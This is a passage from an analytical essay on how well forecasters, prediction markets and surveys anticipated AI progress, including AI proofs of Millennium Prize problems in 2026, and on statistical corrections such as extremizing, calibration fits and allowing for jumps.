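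The Clay Institute hasn't recognized either proof. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication, so it can't recognize either one before late 2028. Many of the forecasts below depend on that recognition or on journal publication, so they remain unresolved even though the proofs exist.

### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

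AI researchers expected the longest wait. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

In 2025 the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 81% or higher and another quarter gave 30% or lower.

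A solution counts toward the 2030 deadline only if the Clay Institute has recognized it by then, so someone would have to publish the proof by the end of 2028. By the same rule, a yes by 2027 would need a proof published by the end of 2025. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps to run the panel, therefore gave it only a 2% chance in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. That forecast will almost certainly turn out well, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026.

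Mayland said the two-year rule allowed him to "extremize" this forecast. He meant that reading the rules closely made him confident, not that he was correcting a crowd's average.

Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030 and 80% by 2040. The biggest influence was a remark at the start of 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Later press reports suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was a serious estimate or hype. The estimate was only a few months too early, although a different company produced the proof.

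Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven prize problems, which were on average 100 years old by Mayland's rough estimate. He was unsure how much to infer from AI's scores on tests such as FrontierMath, because the prize problems require much longer thought. But he recognized that a problem that is very hard for people could be easier for AI, and he thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

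The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 20.5% chance by 2030, about half Mayland's figure. Mayland suggested that some superforecasters might not have seen Hassabis's remark, or might have put more weight on the Clay Institute's rules.

Todd had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. He hadn't expected AI to do so well on FrontierMath so soon, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

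### Forecasts on Metaculus

In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in December 2035. Forecasters gave a 26.5% chance that it would happen before 2030 and a 25% chance that it would happen after August 2045. The question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work alone and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

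This forecast had become less optimistic while AI was improving. In January 2025, Metaculus showed a median of December 2033 and a 39.3% chance before 2030. But there were only 14 forecasters then and 17 in June 2026, so a few people could have caused the whole change.

In November 2025, a larger group of 230 forecasters on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened. So the crowd expected a long wait and also thought AI was less likely than not to produce the solution.

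Metaculus forecasts of when anyone would next solve a Millennium Prize Problem were inconsistent. In November 2025, 61 people gave a median date of September 2031, with a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. But on an older question, *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 people had given a 58% chance. That question had closed to new forecasts, so they could no longer update theirs.

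The site also had two very different median dates for the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025, 65 forecasters had a median of April 2044 on a related question listed beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021). They gave a 25% chance of a date before June 2030 and a 25% chance of one after February 2075. On another question, the median of 21 forecasters in November 2025 was December 2059.

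In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the Metaculus date was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to about 2035 by the time Alpöge announced the proof. Many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so Mowshowitz assumes their real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though not close to 2026. Some experts expected a much longer wait. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

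People following the subject had seen both failures and successes. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had improved a related result. On October 6, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving an important open problem. Alpöge's timeline of the work that led to the proof begins with one of OpenAI's announcements from that day and ends on November 16. Someone forecasting in July couldn't have known about that announcement, which came three months later.

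### Market prices

Manifold's traders, who use play money, were somewhat more optimistic about AI than the LEAP panel was, but their prices varied between similar markets. In July 2025, the price was 31% in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* For the range 2025–2029, it was also 31% in one market titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* but 55% in another with the same title.

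The markets also disagreed over longer periods. The first of the two markets on the year of a solution gave a total probability of 64% for one before 2035, but in February 2026 the price in Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* was 50%.

Kalshi's traders bet real money on when the Clay Institute would next award a Millennium Prize, but the bet didn't depend on who solved the problem. Their prices in June 2026, listed in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, implied a 38% chance of an award before 2030 and a 58% chance before 2035.

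The table compares the forecasts for the period to about 2030. "End of 2029" means the same as "before 2030".

| Forecasters | Chance | Deadline | Main conditions | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20.4% | End of 2030 | AI may only assist; Clay must recognize the solution | Panel of 339 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2025 | 20.5% | End of 2030 | Same | Panel of 60 |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 39.3% | End of 2029 | AI works alone; peer-reviewed journal | 14 |
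| Metaculus, June 2026 | 26.5% | End of 2029 | Same | 17 |
| Manifold, yes/no market, July 2025 | 31% | End of 2029 | AI works alone; peer-reviewed paper or accepted Clay submission | 173 |
| Manifold, first market on the year, July 2025 | 31% | End of 2029 | Formally accepted proof | 53 |
| Manifold, second market on the year, July 2025 | 55% | End of 2029 | Formally accepted proof | 46 |
| Kalshi, June 2026 | 38% | End of 2029 | Anyone may solve it; Clay must award the prize | Not given |

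The different conditions could lead to different answers about the same proof. Alpöge guided Claude toward the Riemann proof, so it may not meet a requirement that the AI work alone. The Navier–Stokes proof is more likely to meet that requirement. But the Clay Institute poses the Navier–Stokes problem in four versions, and OpenAI's system proved the two that amount to a disproof. Kalshi's general rule excludes disproofs, so the result might not count on Kalshi even if the institute awards a prize for it.

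Kalshi's shorter-term prices also suggest that some traders had overlooked the two-year rule. Traders put the chance of an award before 2028 at 13%, although that would have required a solution published by the end of 2025. They put the chance of an award before 2029 at 33%, which under the rule would mean at least a 33% chance that someone would publish a solution by the end of 2026. Traders are more likely to have been confused about the rules than to have made such a remarkably good forecast in June.

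Other markets covered only the Riemann hypothesis. In February 2026, the 16 traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* gave a 20% chance to a proof by people and AI together, 3% to one by AI alone, and 75% to no proof. In June, Coinrithm listed a Manifold price of 42% on AI resolving the hypothesis before 2035.

A low price on one company making a discovery can be right even when the discovery itself is a surprise. In April, Manifold's market *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* was at 3%. Those who bet against OpenAI were right, because the proof came from Anthropic.

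### How likely the forecasts made a result in 2026

AI researchers could give a median date of 2054 and still think success was possible by 2026. If they thought AI had the same chance of success each year until it succeeded, a median almost 30 years away would imply a 2.3% chance per year, or about 4% by September 2026. If they expected the chance to rise as AI improved, the same median would imply a lower figure for 2026.

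In 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved before June 2030. Spread evenly over about five years, that is 5% a year, or about 7% by November 2026. Their later median date of 2035 implies about 8% a year if the yearly chance was constant.

These results were therefore unlikely under the forecasts, but not close to impossible. A single event that was given a 4% or 7% chance is weak evidence that a forecast was badly calibrated. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are also not two independent tests, since the same improvement in AI could have made both more likely.

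A more confident forecast could have been much worse. Mowshowitz describes one in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a Riemann proof within a 40-day period and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". If the median date for a proof is 2035 and the yearly chance is constant, the chance in 40 days is almost 0.9%, about 17 times as high. On a logarithmic score, where lower is better, Claude's forecast scored 7.6, and a forecast of 0.9% would have scored 4.7. Claude later concluded that its biggest mistake was failing to consider why someone might ask. The question itself was evidence that a proof might already exist.

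### The market on P versus NP

P versus NP is the Millennium problem that asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for its solution was September 2072. In November 2026, after the Riemann proof, traders on Kalshi within a week raised their estimate of the chance of a resolution before 2028 from about 5% to more than 50%.

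Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, but also argued that the earlier 5% had been too low. The price for the end of 2026 was the most clearly too high, since it implied a 16% chance that someone would produce a verified solution in the remaining 37 days. Mowshowitz had no strong view on the new price for 2028 and thought the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

Raising the forecast for P versus NP from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. By Bayes' rule, the Riemann proof would justify that increase only if it was 19 times as likely when a resolution of P versus NP was coming before 2028 as when it wasn't. Suppose the proof had a 30% chance in the first case and a 5% chance in the second. It would then multiply the odds by only 6, which raises a 5% forecast to 24%. If the forecast should have started at 10%, it would rise to 40%. So a large increase was reasonable, but going above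 50% needs either a higher starting forecast or a closer connection between the two problems.

Traders had seemed to react much less to a result closer to P versus NP. According to Raw Story's *'God help us'* (2026), OpenAI and then Anthropic announced in October that AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger claim than the common view that P and NP are different. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, responded that computer scientists "should probably put a little more weight" on the possibility that P equals NP. Yet the market price was still about 5% in mid-November.

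## Does compression explain why AI gains were underpredicted?

Compression toward 50% can't explain why crowds gave low probabilities to AI results that then happened. It makes unlikely events look too likely, so undoing it would have lowered those forecasts and made the errors larger. Compression toward a low starting estimate could explain some of the errors, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Outdated trends and a lack of information about unreleased models explain more, especially for forecasts of test scores.

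### Why extremizing would have made the misses worse

In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Multiplying the log odds of that forecast (−3.75) by √3, the factor that worked well on Metaculus, gives −6.49, or a probability of about 0.15%. AI won gold, so this correction would have raised the superforecasters' logarithmic penalty from 3.8 to 6.5. The same correction would have lowered the experts' forecast from 8.6% to 1.6% and raised their penalty from 2.5 to 4.1.

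The Brier score captures little of this damage. The superforecasters' score would have worsened only from 0.955 to 0.997, because the worst possible score is 1.

If compression toward 50% did affect the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast that AI would win gold, it made their forecast more accurate, because correcting for it lowers the number to 0.15%. Asking instead whether AI would fail to win gold gives the same result, since the correction raises that forecast from 97.7% to 99.85%.

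The same problem affects forecasts of high test scores. In a normal distribution, a result has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations above the mean, and a 0.15% chance of being more than about three above it. Extremizing would lower the first probability to about the second, so a two-standard-deviation surprise would become a three-standard-deviation one.

### Compression toward a low starting estimate

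The inference makes more sense if forecasts stay too close to a low prior instead of to 50%. Suppose forecasters start from a prior of 10%, and two of them each find independent evidence that raises their estimate to 25%. Each piece of evidence triples the odds, from 1/9 to 1/3. Together they multiply the odds by 9, which brings the probability to 50%.

A correction with d = 2 gives this answer if it measures distance from the prior. If it measures distance from 50%, it squares the odds of 1/3 to give odds of 1/9, or a probability of 10%, which is where the forecasters started before either found any evidence.

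An AI breakthrough could fit this description. Most people might give it little chance before studying the question, and those who study it might each find a different reason to expect it sooner. But this could explain the Olympiad forecast only if the prior was below the superforecasters' 2.3%. With a prior of 1%, a correction of √3 raises the forecast to just 4.2%. Raising it to 50% would take a factor of about 5.4, which requires at least six forecasters with largely separate evidence. If the prior was 5%, the superforecasters had found evidence against a gold medal, and a correction of √3 lowers their forecast to 1.3%.

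Resolved questions can show which center is right. The table shows how often events should happen if the right d is 2.

| Crowd's forecast | Frequency if the center is 50% | Frequency if the center is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 25% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

Researchers can also look for the center directly, by asking people for an estimate before they study a question or by counting how often similar questions resolved yes. Better-informed forecasters provide another clue, because extra evidence tends to move people further from the prior.

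### Forecasts already above 50%

Compression toward 50% makes a crowd understate the probability of events that it already considers likely. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, and a 65% chance that it would raise its rating for autonomous behavior. Both ratings rose, so extremizing with d = √3 would have improved the forecasts by moving them to 67% and 75%.

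But the respondents gave only a 30% chance to a higher rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which also happened. The correction lowers this forecast to 19%. It worsens the average Brier score over the three questions from 0.258 to 0.278.

Respondents' comments suggest why the 30% was too low. According to Epoch AI, many argued that AI would struggle to devise truly new threats. OpenAI's definition also covered giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents didn't expect AI to do that so soon. They had misjudged what AI could do, and pooling their opinions more aggressively would have made the error worse.

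Most of the well-known misses resemble the 30% forecast. The crowds gave less than a 50% chance to the Olympiad medal, the test scores in the 2022 tournament, and a solution to a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People discussing AI forecasting often start with a surprising result and then look at what forecasters had predicted. Choosing cases this way makes even a calibrated crowd's forecasts look too moderate.

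Suppose a calibrated crowd answers 300 questions, giving 100 events a 10% chance, 100 a 30% chance, and 100 a 60% chance. Of these, 10, 30 and 60 happen, respectively. The average forecast for the 100 events that happened is only 46%, so someone who studied just those events might conclude that the crowd was far too cautious. In general, if p is the probability a calibrated crowd gives each event, its average forecast for the events that happen is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, taken over all events. This average reaches 100% only if every forecast is either 0% or 100%.

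*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed how badly this can mislead. The paper simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the noise made up two thirds of the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and another always predicted the overall average of zero. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it. The table shows their mean squared errors.

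| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always predicts zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Adds 2.5 to the predictable part | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but looks best on the highest outcomes. Very high outcomes usually include a lot of lucky noise, which nobody could have predicted. When the outcome is 2, for example, the ideal forecast averages only 0.67.

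The effect is strongest when outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster wins even on the highest outcomes if the noise is small enough. AI results a few years ahead are hard to predict, so we should expect even good forecasters to be greatly surprised by some of them.

The solution is to group cases by the forecast instead of by the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. If an item sells no units on some day, the forecast for it was almost certainly too high, because a forecast can't be negative, so the error isn't evidence about the forecaster's skill. A fair test is whether all the items forecast to sell, say, five units sold five on average. For AI, we would take all the events that a crowd gave about a 10% chance and count how many happened.

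A scoring method can also put more weight on high outcomes without creating this problem. Lerch and colleagues scored the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome exceeding various high thresholds, and included the cases where it didn't. The ideal forecaster then came first again, and the extremist came last by a wide margin.

Selection probably affects the mathematical results of 2026 most. People remember the problems AI solved, but they said much less about forecasts for the problems it tried and failed to solve. Selection also affects any list of long-range forecasts that AI has already passed.

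But selection doesn't explain all the misses. Open Philanthropy's review, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), included every question that had a clear answer, whether or not the result was surprising. The crowd still underestimated test scores, and the difference between its performance on these questions and on those about computing power and research papers was unlikely to be due to chance. Prieto also looked for near misses, where a record fell just before the deadline, and thought none of the largest errors were of this kind.

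Other complete sets of forecasts erred in the opposite direction, which FrontierMath alone would not show. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts were too high for nearly every test except FrontierMath. The AI Futures Project found in July 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

### A wrong slope or a wrong intercept?

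In the calibration equation, compression toward 50% appears as a slope above 1, and a lean toward no appears as a positive intercept.

The next table applies each correction to the superforecasters' probabilities from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. All four results happened. The third column multiplies the original log odds by √3, and the fourth adds 1 to the original log odds.

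| Result | Superforecasters | Corrected for compression | Corrected for a lean toward no | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 1.9% | 21.8% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 1.2% | 17.4% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 8.4% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.15% | 6.0% | 8.6% |

Adding 1 to the superforecasters' log odds brings their forecasts close to those of the experts, who did better. The experts' log odds were 1.0 to 1.5 higher on all four questions, so the difference between the groups looks much more like a constant shift in log odds than a multiplier.

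This doesn't give us an intercept to use elsewhere, because when every event in a sample has happened, raising the forecasts always improves the score and the best intercept is infinite. The experts' higher expectations of progress also made them less accurate on other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. If the superforecasters expected too little progress, they did so for AI and not for technology in general.

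A plain lean is even harder to distinguish from compression toward a low prior, because correcting for either one raises many of the same forecasts. Under compression with a prior of 10% and d = 2, events forecast at 25% happen 50% of the time. Under a lean with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 1, they happen 48% of the time. The gap is wider for events forecast at 5%, which happen 2.4% of the time under compression and 12.5% under the lean. Researchers therefore need many resolved questions with very low forecasts to tell the two apart.

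It takes fewer questions to tell a lean from compression toward 50%. Suppose a crowd gives 20 independent events a 10% chance each. If the forecasts are compressed but don't lean (slope 1.5, intercept 0), we would expect about 0.7 of the events to happen, with a 3% chance of three or more. If they lean but aren't compressed (slope 1, intercept 1), we would expect 4.6, with an 88% chance of three or more.

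Finding 20 independent AI questions is difficult because one better model can change the answers to many of them at once. The questions must also come from a list written before the results were known.

The available samples don't show whether compression explains why AI gains were underpredicted. Applying Prieto's slope of about 2.1, estimated from 23 early yes/no questions, would lower a 10% forecast of an AI breakthrough to about 1%, but the estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Prieto also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak evidence that forecasters overpredicted progress.

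Metaculus studied 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI in 2023. The ordinary crowd forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. In simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same forecasts scored worse than that almost a quarter of the time, so there was too little data to show that the crowd was miscalibrated. The site's other combined forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and also extremizes, scored a better 0.182. Extremizing may have helped, although the weighting could explain the improvement.

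Even if extremizing did improve the average score on AI questions, that wouldn't show that compression caused the famous misses. Extremizing lowers the probability of events that a crowd already considers unlikely. Most of those events don't happen, so the average score can improve even as the forecasts of the breakthroughs that did happen get worse.

For yes/no questions, compression toward 50% explains at most why crowds weren't more confident about results they expected. It doesn't explain why they gave low probabilities to results that surprised them. A lean toward "no" fits those low forecasts better, though compression toward a very low prior is also possible. But a lean toward "no" only describes the errors, so we still need to know why forecasters expected too little progress.

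### Older trends and misread scales

Forecasters underpredicted AI gains partly because they gave too much weight to an older, slower trend. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best scores by the end of 2026 would be 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. By the end of 2025, the best scores had already reached 40% and 53%.

Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or return to its earlier pace. His forecasts were often halfway between the two trends, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further.

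On Epoch's capabilities index, the slower trend was about 8 points a year and the faster one about 15. Over two years, they imply gains of 16 and 30 points, and the halfway forecast is 23. If both trends are equally likely, 23 has the lowest expected squared error, even though it will be 7 points too low or too high. A halfway forecast that turns out too low was therefore a mistake only if the evidence at the time favored the faster trend.

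Todd's forecasts were compressed in one sense, because they stayed too close to the older trend. Doubling their distance from that trend would have given the right answer, 16 + 2 × 7 = 30. But that correction makes sense for a crowd only if its members have separate evidence of faster progress. A panel that hedges between the same two published trends needs to judge better which one will continue.

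People who extended the recent trend sometimes did much better. Most of the LEAP panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach about 3 hours by the end of 2026, but Todd predicted 6, which seemed on track in October. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records on AI capabilities got much of their advantage by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. This is an informal judgment, but it suggests that they succeeded by using a different model of progress rather than by holding the crowd's view more confidently.

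In the AI Digest survey, the median Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. To find out why, Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave. These suggest that some respondents just described the test as hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Many also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a cybersecurity test because these might attract scrutiny.

Extending a trend can also make a forecast too high. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and some respondents had reasonably argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the S-curve.

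Some forecasters also misread the scale, as Todd did when he thought of gains in points instead of doublings. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who adds 2 points every six months expects 10% after another 18 months, while someone who keeps doubling the score expects 32%.

Misreading the scale causes a large error on a new test such as FrontierMath, where the best score started at 2%, but a small error on a test where the best score starts near the middle of the scale. On Cybench, the score started at 35%, and respondents expected it to rise by 1.1 in log odds, but it rose by 2.1. Misreading the scale can't explain much of that difference.

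### Progress inside AI companies

Forecasters outside AI companies also lack information about models that the companies haven't announced. Cotra registered her FrontierMath forecast on December 13, 2024, when the best published score was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%. As Planned Obsolescence notes, FrontierMath was less than two months old, so there was hardly any trend to extend. OpenAI was probably already testing o3 when Cotra made the forecast. Extremizing couldn't have supplied the missing information, because it only gives more weight to evidence that forecasters already have.

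AI company leaders' forecasts also suggest that inside information helps. Todd found that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated progress. But the leaders may just be more optimistic people, who did well because progress was fast. Inside information also has limits, since OpenAI's researchers didn't expect their model to solve any of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026.

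### Slow updating

Forecasters may also respond too slowly to news. If so, their forecasts should drift in a predictable direction, which rational forecasts don't do. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which tests how AI agents revise their beliefs, explains that if an agent can predict the direction of its next revision from what it already knows, it should have made that revision already. Mathematicians call a sequence with no predictable drift a martingale.

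Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and expects relevant news next month. The news has a one in four chance of raising the forecast to 50% and a three in four chance of lowering it to 10%. The average of the possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, equals today's 20%. If that average were 30%, the forecaster should say 30% now.

The same logic gives a test for slow updating. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measure uncertainty as p(1 − p) and movement as the squared change in the forecast. For a rational forecaster, the average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. In the example, the average movement is 0.03, and uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.16 to 0.13. Someone who updates too slowly moves less than this.

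Augenblick and colleagues found that people underreact to strong evidence and overreact to weak evidence. They gave 500 people a starting probability of 50% and showed them evidence of 16 different strengths. Their fitted curve implies that evidence strong enough to justify an estimate of 90% raises the average person's estimate to only about 83%. People treated the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was. Prices in sports betting and stock options followed a similar pattern, moving too much long before the outcome and too little just before it.

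These results don't clearly predict that people will update slowly about AI. People may well underreact to a result like o3's FrontierMath score, which is strong evidence about next year's scores, but they may overreact to a typical news story, which is weak evidence about what AI will do by 2040. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of signals they receive, which could make them underreact when many new models all point toward faster progress.

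The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel provides some direct evidence. In 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 means the technology of the decade and 8 the technology of the century. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, almost exactly where the experts had started. The superforecasters may have been slow to use information the experts already had, but one revision can't show that the change was predictable. Both groups may have responded correctly to surprising news.

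Even repeated upward revisions can be rational, because we see only one history of AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks a fast trend and a slow trend are equally likely, and the fast trend is real. New results will tend to favor it, so the forecaster's probability for it might rise from 50% to 70% and then to 84%. This rise looks predictable only in hindsight, because the probability would have tended to fall if the slow trend had been real.

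Looking only at events that happened creates the same appearance. In the example with news next month, the average forecast stays at 20% across all cases but rises to 35% in the cases where the event eventually happens.

The rule also applies to the average revision, not the most common one. A forecaster at 9% might have a 90% chance of rising to 10% and a 10% chance of falling to zero. Most revisions would be upward, but the forecast is still rational. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses people whose belief in a claim rises gradually for a long time, and questions the common advice to notice the trend and jump straight to its end. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* similarly argues that predictable updating isn't necessarily irrational, and points to work in macroeconomics.

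Slow updating is therefore a plausible cause of some misses, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for reliance on old trends. A better test would follow many separate AI questions from opening to resolution, including those where the answer was no.

### Forecasts of scores and dates

Extremizing around 50% doesn't change a median forecast. A median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance, and extremizing leaves 50% unchanged. AI researchers' median date for solving a famous mathematical problem would still be about 2054, and the LEAP experts' median FrontierMath score for 2030 would still be 75%.

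The correction changes the rest of the distribution. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. With d = √3, these become 8% and 67%. The correction concentrates probability around the expected date, which makes an early solution less likely.

Extremizing would probably have made many AI forecasts worse, because their ranges were already too narrow. Prieto found that when Metaculus expected too much progress, the true value was more often below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. In Metaculus's study of 88 AI questions about quantities and dates, the extremized forecast did slightly worse than the ordinary one, with an average error score of 0.103 compared with 0.096. One of the analysts commented that the crowd had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, and that extremizing had increased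 that overconfidence.

The main error in forecasts of scores and dates was that the median scores were too low and the median dates too late. Compression toward 50% can't have caused that, but giving too much weight to an older trend could have, and Todd's account shows how this happened to one forecaster. Combining forecasts may have added to the error, depending on whether panelists had different evidence of faster progress or had all seen the same public scores.

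## How can forecasts of AI jumps be corrected?

The right correction depends on why the forecasts were wrong. Extremizing around 50% pushes a low probability of a jump even lower, so it fixes none of the faults in this table.

| Fault | Correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts lean toward slow progress | Shift them by a fitted amount | Needs many resolved questions and goes out of date |
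| The starting estimate ignores jumps | Add a chance of jumps to the trend | Nobody knows the rate of jumps well |
| Private or minority evidence gets too little weight | Ask what others will forecast, or measure how lopsided the forecasts are | Needs extra questions or large groups |
| A single number hides the jump | Ask for and display more of each forecast | More work for forecasters and readers |
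| Traders won't wait for a distant payoff | Pay interest or use shorter contracts | Shorter contracts divide the trading |

### A lean toward slow progress

If a crowd regularly expects too little progress, researchers can fit the calibration equation to resolved AI questions and use the slope and intercept to adjust new forecasts. They should include every resolved question from a list written before the results came in, and record the crowd's forecast at a fixed time before each deadline. They should also fit the equation separately for different types of question, such as test scores and revenue, and for different amounts of time remaining. In Le's analysis of Kalshi, the time remaining explained 30% of the variation in calibration slopes, the subject explained 15%, and differences between subjects in the effect of time explained another 26%.

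AI has few resolved questions, so these groups would be small. Even with 50 independent questions forecast at about 10%, and the slope fixed at 1, the intercept would have a standard error of about 0.5. An intercept of 1, which would raise a 10% forecast to 23%, would be only about two standard errors from zero. One of Le's models reduces this problem by pulling each group's estimate toward the average of all the groups.

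Researchers should then test the correction on later questions than the ones used to fit it. If they split the questions at random instead, the same new AI model could affect questions in both sets, which would make the correction look more reliable than it is.

An old correction can also make forecasts worse once forecasters have adjusted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarizes forecasts from 2021 to 2024 and concludes that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade." Suppose someone had responded by using the errors in Hypermind's forecasts for June 2022 to correct the AI Digest survey's forecasts for the end of 2025. On the log-odds scale, the 2022 results were 0.58 above the forecasts on average across all four tests, and 1.19 above on MATH and MMLU, the two people usually cite.

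| Test | Median forecast | Raised by 0.58 | Raised by 1.19 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 84% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 73% | 83% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 69% | 40.7% |
| Average error | 10 points | 8 points | 14 points | – |

The correction based on all four tests would have helped slightly, while the one based on the two famous misses would have made the forecasts worse. Even the slight improvement depends on the lucky timing of Minerva's release. If Minerva had come out a day later, the 2022 results would have averaged about 0.07 below the forecasts, leaving almost nothing to correct.

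Corrections based on short-term questions may also fail on long-term ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on distant, vague ones, such as when AI will reach human-level general intelligence. No forecast of its arrival has resolved yes, so researchers can't yet fit a correction to such forecasts directly.

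### A starting estimate that includes jumps

The recent trend is a sensible starting point for AI forecasts, since the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the median forecast in its 2022 tournament was more accurate than the trend. But a smooth trend leaves out jumps, so forecasters need to include the chance of a jump in their forecasts.

If jumps arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of at least one in t years is

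1 − e^(−λt)

If jumps happen at a rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one is 18% in one year and 63% in five. The expected number over five years is one, but the chance is below 100% because some five-year periods would have several jumps and others none.

For example, Epoch's capabilities index stood at 166 in September 2026 and was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies a score of 181 a year later. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points and a jump would add 10 points (about eight months of progress), the chance of a score above 190 is about 1% without a jump and 60% with one. The last column of the table combines the two cases, assuming at most one jump.

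| Average rate of jumps per year | Chance of a jump in one year | Chance of a jump in five years | Chance of a score above 190 in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 39% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 63% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 86% | 21% |

Allowing for jumps makes a very high score several times more likely, even at the lowest jump rate in the table. But how much more likely depends heavily on the rate, and one possible jump in about four years is consistent with every rate listed.

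A forecaster who is unsure of the rate of jumps should calculate the chance of a jump under each possible rate, then average those chances. If rates of 0.05 and 0.35 jumps a year are equally likely, the chance of a jump within five years is 52%. Using the average rate of 0.20 would overstate it at 63%. Each year without a jump should also lower the estimated rate. In this example, the first such year lowers the average from 0.20 to 0.18.

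A forecast can easily count a jump twice. The possible jump in 2024 makes a straight line through the index's scores from 2023 to 2026 steeper, so adding a separate chance of jumps to that line would exaggerate future progress. The calculation also assumes that a jump leaves the later pace unchanged, but jumps in past technologies often came with a change of pace.

### "Surprisingly popular" answers

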